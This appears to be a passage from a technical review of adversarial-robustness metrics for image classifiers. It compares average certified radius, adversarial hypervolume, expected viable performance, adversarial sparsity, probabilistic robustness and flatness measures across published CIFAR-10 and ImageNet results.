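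At σ = 0.25, the attack on the noise contributed more to the gain than discarding images did. On its own, the attack raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.537, while discarding raised it to 0.515. With the other two changes already in place, discarding added 0.010 at σ = 0.25, 0.019 at 0.5 and 0.026 at 1.0.

At σ = 0.25, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius zero by only 0.1 points and raised certified accuracy at every other radius tested below the cap. At σ = 1.0, it lowered accuracy at radius zero by 4.7 points. The experiment shows that a method can achieve the highest ACR without training on the hardest images, but it doesn't show that every gain in ACR makes results on those images worse.

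Small differences in ACR also depend on who measures them. Zhai and colleagues reported a higher ACR for MACER than for SmoothAdv at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, while Sun and colleagues found the opposite order at all three.

### What could replace the average

Sun and colleagues recommend two alternatives. When the number of samples and α are fixed, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This avoids penalising a method because one noise level suits small radii and another suits large ones. The table applies the rule to the three noise levels in their CIFAR-10 results:

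| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

By this standard, Gaussian training is better only at radius zero. The methods developed with ACR in mind therefore improved certified accuracy at most radii, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. The loss of accuracy on hard images is easier to see when all methods use the same σ.

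When the number of samples varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large N. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, suppose a user can take only 100 samples per input, accepts α = 0.01 and wants a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1. With unlimited samples, p_A would need to be at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69. With 100 samples, it needs to be about 0.81 to allow for sampling error. The network with all three changes reaches 0.81 on 31.6% of test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

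One network is better than another under this measure only if it has a larger share of images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of networks therefore cannot be ranked. At σ = 0.5, the network with all three changes has the highest ACR but does worst of all the methods at p_A values below 0.75.

Nobody seems to have directly rebutted the paper, and later practice varies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as an important quantity, alongside certified accuracy, and analyses how certified accuracy falls with fewer samples. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a mean certified radius for a network that estimates people's ages. More noise increased the mean radius but made the estimates less accurate, so a mean radius needs to be reported with an accuracy figure in regression too.

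*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at fixed radii and counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures. The paper argues that this prevents a classifier that predicts the majority class under noise from scoring high. This holds only when the classes are reasonably balanced. If 90% of the test traffic were harmless, a classifier that called everything harmless would have 90% certified accuracy at every radius up to the cap. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would reveal this.

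### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, average over budgets in a different way. At each budget they replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability margin described earlier as an alternative to counting attack steps, except that every error counts as zero:

F(z) = the lowest value, over perturbations of size z, of max(0, p(y) − highest probability of any other class)

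F(z) therefore lies between 0 and 1. The adversarial hypervolume of an input is the area under F from zero to the full budget, with the budget scaled to a length of 1. The name comes from multi-objective optimisation, which applies here because the attacker wants both a small perturbation and a small margin.

The computation works as follows:

1. Divide the full budget into N equal steps. Guo and colleagues use N = 10, so the CIFAR-10 budgets run from 0.8/255 to 8/255.
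2. At each budget, run an attack that minimises the margin. They use 20 steps of a version of APGD.
3. Record the margin, or zero if the attack caused an error.
4. Average the N values for each input, then average over the test set.

Suppose an image has margins of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at four equally spaced budgets. Its hypervolume is 0.375. Scoring each correct answer as 1 instead of using its margin would give 0.75, the share of budgets at which the network classifies the image correctly. On a second network, the same image has margins of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. This network is correct at all four budgets, so the image scores 1 when only correctness counts, but its hypervolume is only 0.16.

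Step 4 uses the margin at the end of each interval, where it is lowest, so it underestimates the area. Because F never rises, the shortfall is at most the difference between the first and last margins divided by N, which can't exceed 0.1 for ten steps. Guo and colleagues found that using more than ten points changed the result little, but they tested this on an adversarially trained network. On a standard network, the margin may fall from near 1 to zero within the first interval, and the calculation would miss that whole area.

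### Hypervolume and robust accuracy in published networks

Guo and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench and one that they trained with a gradually rising budget. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks with a full budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.061 |
| Guo and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
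| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.364 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 57.13% | 0.429 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.68% | 61.77% | 0.499 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 62.37% | 0.394 |
| Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 90.56% | 63.55% | 0.499 |
| Huang and colleagues, averaged weights | 91.23% | 64.57% | 0.498 |
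| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 66.04% | 0.440 |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and hypervolume generally agree. Both measures separate the standard network from the nine adversarially trained ones, but their rankings of those nine are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03). The last network has the highest clean and robust accuracy of the nine but only the seventh-highest hypervolume.

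This is probably because its confidence is low. Its accuracy is between 72% and 92% at every budget tested, so a hypervolume of 0.429 implies an average margin of about 0.46 to 0.59 on correct answers.

Guo and colleagues also retrained their own network without synthetic images. Robust accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84% and clean accuracy from 90.15% to 86.60%, but hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563, higher than any value in the table. They attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that researchers should report both measures.

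Like the cross-entropy loss, hypervolume depends on the scale of the logits. Scaling them up moves it towards the average robust accuracy over the tested budgets, and scaling them down moves it towards zero. Reporting that average alongside hypervolume is useful because it can be computed from the same attack runs and its true value doesn't depend on the scale.

Guo and colleagues also present hypervolume as a way to compare weak defences whose robust accuracies are all near zero. They tested JPEG compression and two other ways of altering images before classification, each under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy rose in all six cases, while hypervolume fell in five. For JPEG compression under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy was 3.19% and hypervolume was 0.0001. Both figures can be right only if the images still classified correctly under attack have an average margin below 0.005, so the two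 figures probably come from different runs.

The ImageNet results also need caution because the attack was probably too weak. At a budget of 4/255, it left a standard ResNet-50 with 26.98% accuracy, although standard networks usually fall to about zero at such budgets. It lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 63.32% to 60.61%. A weak attack would inflate both accuracy and hypervolume. The standard ResNet-50 had a hypervolume of 0.309, almost the same as the 0.310 of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 49.55% robust accuracy.

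### Expected viable performance

An average over all budgets gives credit for accuracy that may be too low to be of any use. A postal service, for example, may save money with a system that reads handwritten addresses only if the error rate is at most 5%. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, use this example to motivate a measure that stops counting once accuracy falls below a threshold τ:

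EVP = ∫ from 0 to D of (robust accuracy at ε) dε

Here D is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. Without a threshold, expected viable performance (EVP) would be the mean distance to an error.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose network A has 90% clean accuracy and its robust accuracy falls linearly to zero at a budget of 8/255. Network B starts at 60% and falls linearly to zero at 16/255. The curves cross at 4/255.

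| Threshold τ | Useful range of A | EVP of A | Useful range of B | EVP of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0/255 | 3.6/255 | 16.0/255 | 4.8/255 |
| 25% | 5.8/255 | 3.3/255 | 9.3/255 | 4.0/255 |
| 50% | 3.6/255 | 2.5/255 | 2.7/255 | 1.5/255 |

B has the larger area with no threshold and with a 25% threshold, but A has the larger area with a 50% threshold. Much of B's area comes from large budgets at which it is wrong more than half the time.

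McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern in four ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks. The standard network had the highest EVP at thresholds above about 95%, a network trained at a budget of 0.25 had the highest between 85% and 95%, and networks trained at larger budgets did best at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 70%, training at a budget of 0.5 gave a higher EVP than training at larger budgets, because the extra robustness from those larger training budgets came mostly at attack budgets where accuracy was already below 70%.

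They would prefer users to choose τ from the costs and benefits of the application. When that isn't possible, they suggest a default that depends on the number of classes K:

τ = 1/K + 0.5 × √[(1/K) × (1 − 1/K)]

This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. At the default threshold, a constant classifier on ten balanced classes has an EVP of zero, because its 10% accuracy never reaches the threshold. On unbalanced data, a constant classifier could exceed the threshold at every budget, and its EVP would then grow without limit.

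Two related measures use parts of the same idea. Accuracy-robustness area is the area between the accuracy curve and the level of random guessing, so it also gives a constant classifier a score of zero on balanced classes, but it has no threshold for usefulness. ROBY, a software tool, computes the fraction of the plausible range of budgets over which accuracy stays above a threshold. Its result depends on which range is considered plausible, and it ignores how far accuracy exceeds the threshold.

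McCoppin and colleagues compute EVP by measuring accuracy at a series of budgets and joining the points with straight lines. They recommend spacing the budgets at most 0.1 apart in ℓ2 distance and using a PGD step size smaller than that spacing. Covering budgets up to 2 then requires at least 20 attacks on the whole test set, so EVP takes far more computation than robust accuracy at one budget.

The sharp threshold makes EVP sensitive to small differences in accuracy. With τ = 70%, a network whose accuracy stays at 71% up to a budget of 2 has an EVP of at least 1.42, while one that stays at 69% has an EVP of zero. On 1,000 test images, accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between these two networks could be due to chance. Recalculating EVP at thresholds a few points higher and lower would show whether a ranking depends on such a difference.

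## Counting the perturbations that succeed

Two measures account for how many perturbations succeed, which robust accuracy leaves out. Adversarial sparsity measures how much freedom an attacker needs in choosing a perturbation to find an error, and probabilistic robustness measures how often random perturbations cause one.

### A linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions

The worst perturbation and a typical one can have very different effects. Suppose an input with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 from a flat decision boundary, and the perturbation budget is 0.5 in the same norm. An attacker who moves the input straight towards the boundary reaches it with half the budget.

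A random perturbation of length 0.5 spreads that length over all 3,072 dimensions. Its movement towards the boundary has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.009

A random perturbation would have to move the input almost 28 standard deviations to cause an error. The chance of that is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so no feasible number of random trials would find the error.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to fool a linear classifier in d dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest successful perturbation, or about 14 in this example. An attacker who can search for the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace needs one about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest. To succeed with a budget of twice the distance to the boundary, this attacker needs a subspace of about 768 dimensions, a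 quarter of the total.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input. Its robust accuracy would be zero, the same as with no defence. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is how large a randomly placed set of perturbations must be before an attacker restricted to it can succeed. They consider only perturbations that use the whole budget.

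For ℓ2 attacks, the set contains all perturbations within an angle α of a random direction u:

Sparsity(x) = average over u of the smallest α at which some perturbation in the set causes an error

The angle is in radians, and a larger value means a more robust network. In the linear example, every perturbation within 60° of the shortest path to the boundary succeeds, because cos 60° = 0.25/0.5. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to that path, so it is about 30° from the nearest perturbation that succeeds. The sparsity is therefore about 0.52.

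More generally, an input at distance d from a flat boundary has a sparsity of about arcsin(d/ε). For a linear classifier, sparsity therefore adds no information beyond the minimum distance. It can add information for a neural network, whose boundaries may curve or surround the input on several sides.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker starts at a random corner of the budget, where each pixel value goes up or down by ε. The attacker may then change the first m of these choices, in a random order fixed in advance. Sparsity is the average of the smallest m that allows an error, so on CIFAR-10 it ranges from 0 to 3,072.

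### How to estimate it, and what it costs

Olivier and Raj estimate ℓ2 sparsity for one input as follows:

1. Draw 100 random directions.
2. For each direction, start with an angle halfway between 0 and π.
3. Run 20 steps of PGD, projecting each step back into the allowed angle as well as the budget.
4. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller angle. If it fails, try a larger one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten searches, halving the remaining range each time.
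6. Average the final angles over the 100 directions.

This takes 20,000 gradient steps per input, 100 times as many as 20-step PGD with ten restarts. A graphics card can process the directions together, so the computation takes only a few seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-18.

If PGD misses an error, the search moves to a larger angle, so a weak attack overestimates sparsity. The estimate depends little on the choice of directions but varies widely across inputs. For a standard network, the standard deviation across inputs was 0.144 for ℓ2 sparsity and 52.8 for ℓ∞ sparsity. With 1,000 inputs, the standard errors are therefore about 0.005 and 1.7.

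### Why sparsity is not a count

Sparsity reflects the number of successful perturbations only if they are spread out evenly. Olivier and Raj show that if k successful corners are scattered at random, ℓ∞ sparsity on CIFAR-10 is roughly 3,072 − log₂ k. A sparsity of 57 would then mean that about one corner in 2⁵⁷ succeeds. Removing 99% of the successful corners would raise the sparsity by only about 7.

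When successes are clustered, sparsity can be high even if half of all corners cause an error. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever it raises one particular pixel value. Half of all corners raise it, and for those the sparsity is zero. For the other half, the random order takes about 1,536 changes on average to reach that value. The overall sparsity is therefore about 768, far higher than that of any network in the experiments.

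### Leading robust networks

The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns use separately trained versions of every network except the standard one.

| Network | ℓ2 robust accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.19% | 277 |
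| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 73.4% | 0.539 | 52.08% | 231 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 0.515 | 57.5% | 209 |
| Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34 | – | – | 57.5% | 227 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 80.5% | 0.590 | 62.5% | 215 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.83% | 202 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.91% | 213 |

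Networks with similar robust accuracy can differ in sparsity. Under ℓ2 attacks, a network with 80.5% robust accuracy has a sparsity of 0.590, and one with 80.4% has a sparsity of 0.545. Under ℓ∞ attacks, two networks with 57.5% robust accuracy have sparsities of 209 and 227.

The ℓ∞ accuracies are less precise than they look. For all the published networks, they are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each network was tested on about 240 images, giving a standard error of about 3 points. Guo and colleagues measured 57.71% for the Rade network and 63.55% for what appears to be the same Huang network in the hypervolume experiments described earlier, so the two networks may not be equally accurate after all.

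Among the 11 adversarially trained networks tested under ℓ∞ attacks, those with higher accuracy tend to have lower sparsity (rank correlation about −0.8). Under ℓ2 attacks, accuracy and sparsity are almost unrelated (about 0.2).

The negative correlation doesn't mean that accurate networks are more fragile, because Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over inputs on which the attack can succeed. They suggest that training probably fixes the inputs with the fewest harmful perturbations first, which lowers the average sparsity of the rest. Averaging confidence over successful attacks creates the same selection problem.

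One remedy is to compare networks only on inputs where all of them are vulnerable. Another, which the paper mentions, is to give robust inputs the maximum value, 3,072. But that is more than ten times any measured average, so the score would mostly reflect robust accuracy.

### Defences that fail against strong attacks

Sparsity can distinguish between networks whose robust accuracy is zero. Olivier and Raj tested three ways of altering an image before classification: JPEG compression and spatial smoothing, which both remove fine detail, and feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels. Robust accuracy under a strong attack is zero with all three.

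| Defence on a standard ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity | ℓ∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |

No defence raised ℓ2 sparsity. JPEG compression and spatial smoothing raised ℓ∞ sparsity by 24 and 21, respectively, but both lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points and remained far below adversarial training.

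Olivier and Raj conclude that these two defences block some ℓ∞ perturbations and don't merely hide useful gradients. That conclusion depends on the attack used to estimate sparsity, which also follows gradients. They approximated the gradients of the image-processing steps, and a poor approximation would raise the measured sparsity even if the defences blocked no perturbations. A search that doesn't use gradients could check whether this happened.

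### Data augmentation without adversarial training

Olivier and Raj also trained standard networks with data augmentation, which alters or combines the training images without an attack. All of these networks had 0% robust accuracy.

| Augmentation, applied to every image | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity | ℓ∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| Cropping and resizing | 93.7% | 0.225 | 64.0 |
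| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 94.58% | 0.185 | 50.8 |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 93.75% | 0.157 | 71.1 |
| Cutout (masks part of the image) | 94.16% | 0.225 | 62.2 |
| RICAP (joins crops from four images) | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

RICAP raised ℓ2 sparsity by about half and ℓ∞ sparsity by 85%. The paper states that every scheme except CutMix raised both values, but Mixup lowered ℓ2 sparsity when applied to every image. When applied to half of the images, Mixup raised ℓ2 sparsity to 0.202.

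They think RICAP has untapped potential, but they note that in earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues, RICAP was the worst augmentation to combine with adversarial training and CutMix was the best. A gain in sparsity on a standard network is therefore a poor predictor of whether an augmentation will improve adversarial training.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness drops the search for harmful perturbations and samples them at random. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the statistical framework to work by Webb and colleagues in 2018. For one input, the measure is

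PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is random

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn this into a yes-or-no verdict with a tolerance ρ:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs with PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ

If the network classifies an input correctly under 97% of random perturbations, the input passes at ρ = 0.05 but fails at ρ = 0.01. Mean robust loss instead uses only the worst perturbation of each input, then averages over inputs.

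They also proposed a training method that lowers the average loss over the worst small share of random perturbations, a quantity known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). On CIFAR-10, they drew uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
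| PGD training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| CVaR training | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

Of the three networks, the CVaR network does best under random noise and worst under attack. The ranking also depends on ρ, since the standard network does better than the PGD-trained one at ρ = 0.1 but worse at ρ = 0.01.

Estimates near the threshold are noisy. Robey and colleagues used 100 samples per input, according to a later critique by Mu and Lim. An input with a true error rate of 2% should fail at ρ = 0.01, but with 100 samples it has a 40% chance of showing at most one error and passing.

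### Whether to count inputs that were already wrong

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it. Its ProbAcc score covers only inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last column below multiplies ProbAcc by clean accuracy to cover all test inputs, counting those misclassified without noise as failures.

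| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), initially correct inputs | ProbAcc(0.01), all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

PGD training ranks first when only initially correct inputs are counted and last when all inputs are counted. Robey's definition compares each prediction with the true label, so a stable wrong answer lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues object to including misclassified inputs because a network shouldn't get credit for being "robustly wrong", but Robey's definition gives no such credit.

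The last column is more useful to someone who needs correct answers in noisy conditions. At this noise level, simple training on random noise does best in that column. With noise four times as large, the PGD-trained network does best on both measures. Its accuracy over all inputs is about 80%, compared with 66% for the network trained on noise.

### Tower robustness

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object to the tolerance level because it needs its own justification, makes the result harder to interpret, and lets a researcher raise the score by choosing a more lenient value. Testing whether an input meets the tolerance also requires choosing a significance level.

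They propose a measure without either parameter, tower robustness, which is the probability that a network correctly classifies a random perturbation of a random input. The name comes from the tower law, by which averaging over perturbations and then over inputs gives the overall average. Tower robustness is the same quantity as the accuracy under random noise that Robey and colleagues reported.

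Averaging also hides how failures are distributed across inputs. A network that fails on 5% of the perturbations of every input has a tower robustness of 95%, and so does one that fails on all perturbations of 5% of inputs and never on the other inputs. At ρ = 0.01, the first network has a ProbAcc of 0% and the second has a ProbAcc of 95%.

Mu and Lim estimate lower and upper bounds instead of reporting the average directly:

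1. Choose a tolerance κ and a significance level α, both 0.1 by default.
2. Test random perturbations of each input. An exact binomial test decides whether there are few enough errors to conclude that the failure rate is at most κ.
3. Find the share q of inputs that pass.
4. Compute the bounds:

Lower bound = (1 − κ) × (q − α) / (1 + α)

Upper bound = 1 − κ + κ × q / (1 − α)

With the default settings, 22 perturbations without an error are enough for an input to pass. With κ = 0.01, it takes 230.

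This bound also has parameters. A lenient tolerance raises ProbAcc, but here any choice is meant to give a valid bound, and smaller values usually give a tighter one.

Mu and Lim tested six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the 10,000 test images from each. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the CVaR network had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%, followed by PGD training at just above 80%. On MNIST, every method had a high lower bound except standard training and a method designed for provable robustness.

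The default settings can't produce the CIFAR-10 result of 90.6%, because the lower bound would be only 0.74 even if every input passed. The result must come from smaller values of κ and α. The lower bound is loose partly because of a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − α, which would raise the maximum to 0.90. The default upper bound can't fall below 0.90, so it gives very little information about a weak network.

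The lower bound can also rank networks differently from tower robustness itself, because inputs that fail the test add nothing to the bound. The bound is higher for PGD training than for standard training, but Robey and colleagues measured a lower average accuracy under noise for PGD training (84.15%) than for standard training (91.31%).

A simpler approach is to estimate the average directly from one random perturbation of each of 10,000 test images. This requires neither κ nor α, and the standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points.

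### When each question is the right one

The failure rate under random perturbations is suited to faults and noise that aren't caused by an attacker. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if noise causes an error on one picture in 10,000, the system makes about 11 such errors an hour. That number can't be calculated from robust accuracy. A user can choose a tolerable failure rate based on how many inputs the system handles and how serious an error is.

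The test noise also has to resemble the real noise. Uniform noise within an ℓ∞ budget is convenient, but sensors and image compression produce other patterns. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where the noise distribution is unknown.

An attacker needs only one successful perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-18 that stayed correct on 97.64% of random perturbations at a budget of 0.03, averaged over initially correct images, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Robust accuracy is the right measure against attackers who can use gradients or copy perturbations from a similar network. Failure rates matter when an attacker can only guess, because a rate of one in a million means the attacker needs about a million attempts on average.

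Sparsity is mainly a research tool for comparing networks that all fail under a full attack. Olivier and Raj themselves recommend keeping accuracy as the main measure for strong defences.

Noise tests can still provide evidence of worst-case errors within the budget if the noise is much larger than the budget. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions has a 1% error rate under noise of typical length 5.54, its nearest error must be 0.23 from the clean input. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly followed this relationship closely.

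Predicting the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise can miss a closer error. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found that the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", a rate that implied an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any class found one at 0.024.

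## Do flatness, margin and sensitivity predict robustness on new data?

Researchers also use secondary measures to explain or predict how well a network's robustness carries over from its training images to new ones. Flatness measures how little the loss changes when the network's weights change, and sensitivity measures how much the output changes when the input changes. Researchers can use the margin in the same way if they compute it on training images.

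### The robust generalization gap

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, judge such measures by how well they track the robust generalization gap:

Robust generalization gap = robust error on test inputs − robust error on training inputs

Robust overfitting widens this gap. But a small gap is only good news if robust error on the training inputs is also low. Stutz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images for eight published CIFAR-10 networks, including these two:

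| Network | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 49.2% | 57.6% | 8.4 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 19.2% | 40.8% | 21.6 |

The first network has less than half the gap of the second, yet it fails on far more test images. Its gap is small because it never learned to withstand attacks on about half of its training images. A network that always predicts the same class has a gap of zero and a robust error of 90% on ten balanced classes.

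### Flatness of the robust loss

Training finds weights that give a low loss on the training images, and the best weights for new images are usually slightly different. If the loss changes slowly around the trained weights, this mismatch should do little harm. Stutz and colleagues turned the idea into two measures of how much the robust loss rises when the weights w change by ν:

Average-case flatness = average over random ν of [robust loss at w + ν] − robust loss at w

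Worst-case flatness = maximum over ν of [robust loss at w + ν] − robust loss at w

with ‖ν(l)‖ ≤ ξ · ‖w(l)‖ for every layer l

Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter loss. The limit ξ is relative to the length of each layer's weight vector. With ξ = 0.5, a layer whose weight vector has length 10 can change by up to 5.

The average case works as follows:

1. Estimate the robust loss of the unchanged network with PGD, as before.
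2. Add a random change to every layer, using ξ = 0.5.
3. Run PGD again on the changed network, since the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten random changes, average the losses, and subtract the loss from step 1.

For the worst case, PGD changes the weights and images together to raise the loss. Here ξ is much smaller (the paper gives both 0.00075 and 0.003) because the loss rises very quickly in the worst direction.

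Random changes to the weights of the baseline network from the overfitting experiments raised its robust loss from 3.91 to about 5.1 on average, an average-case flatness of 1.21. For the network trained with additional unlabelled images, the loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.50.

### Why the curvature has to be scaled

An older measure of flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction.

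The curvature depends on the size of the weights, which may not affect the network's predictions. In the ResNet-18 that Stutz and colleagues used, a normalisation step follows every convolutional layer and cancels any constant factor in that layer's weights. Doubling those weights leaves the predictions the same, but each weight then has to move twice as far to have the same effect, so the curvature falls to a quarter of its value.

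Their results match this closely:

| Weights of the baseline network | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Robust error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7,936 | 62.8% | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Unchanged | 1,990 | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 505 | 62.8% | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The eigenvalue varied by a factor of almost 16 across three networks that behave identically. The scaled measures barely changed, and Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling. The eigenvalue also did not correctly rank networks from different training methods by robustness. It was 5,773 for a network with a robust error of 58.6% and 2,484 for another with a robust error of 61.2%. Within a single training run, however, it rose as the network overfitted.

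### How well flatness tracks robust loss

Stutz and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between average-case flatness and robust loss on test images across all the networks they trained. (A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear trend.) The correlation was 0.54 for worst-case flatness, and 0.27 for average-case flatness measured on the clean loss instead of the robust loss. Squaring these values shows that a straight line accounts for about 72%, 29% and 7% of the variation in robust loss.

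Worst-case flatness is also noisy. Retraining the baseline in the same way changed its flatness from 6.49 to 5.1, so a one-point difference between two training methods may be due to chance.

The table gives some of the networks at the end of training, each with one change to the baseline:

| Change to the baseline | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
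|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Adversarial changes to the weights during training | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 30.0% | 56.2% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Limit on the size of each weight | 39.0% | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks flat minima | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
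| SiLU activation function | 5.6% | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| None | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The flat networks are mostly the ones that didn't fit their attacked training images closely. That makes it hard to credit flatness itself for the lower test error, because a method that prevents overfitting could produce both. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest of the 19 networks that Stutz and colleagues compare, but nine of the others had a lower robust test error. With early stopping, its robust error was 56.9%, compared with 54.6% for the early-stopped baseline.

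Stutz and colleagues point out that the eight published networks, which all used early stopping, are more robust and flatter than their own. Among the eight, however, the flatter networks tend to have higher robust loss (rank correlation about −0.8) and higher robust error (about −0.6). Eight networks is a small sample, but this is the opposite of the main result, so the 0.85 may mostly reflect the difference between networks that overfitted badly and networks that didn't.

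The flattest of the eight models, by Pang and colleagues, has an average-case flatness of 0.08 and the highest robust loss, 1.98. It classifies 85% of clean images correctly, but its loss on them is 1.84, close to the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Its logits must therefore be small, and small logits make the loss change slowly in every direction. Scaling by layer doesn't correct for this, because it removes the effect of weight changes that leave the output the same, and shrinking the logits changes the output.

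Average-case flatness is also an odd predictor because in the main results it is computed on test images, which requires measuring the robust loss it is supposed to predict. When Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on training images instead, it still tracked robust loss on test images, but less closely.

### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues tested whether flatness, margin and other measures hold up across many ways of training. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, varying eight settings:

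- the architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two wide ResNets)
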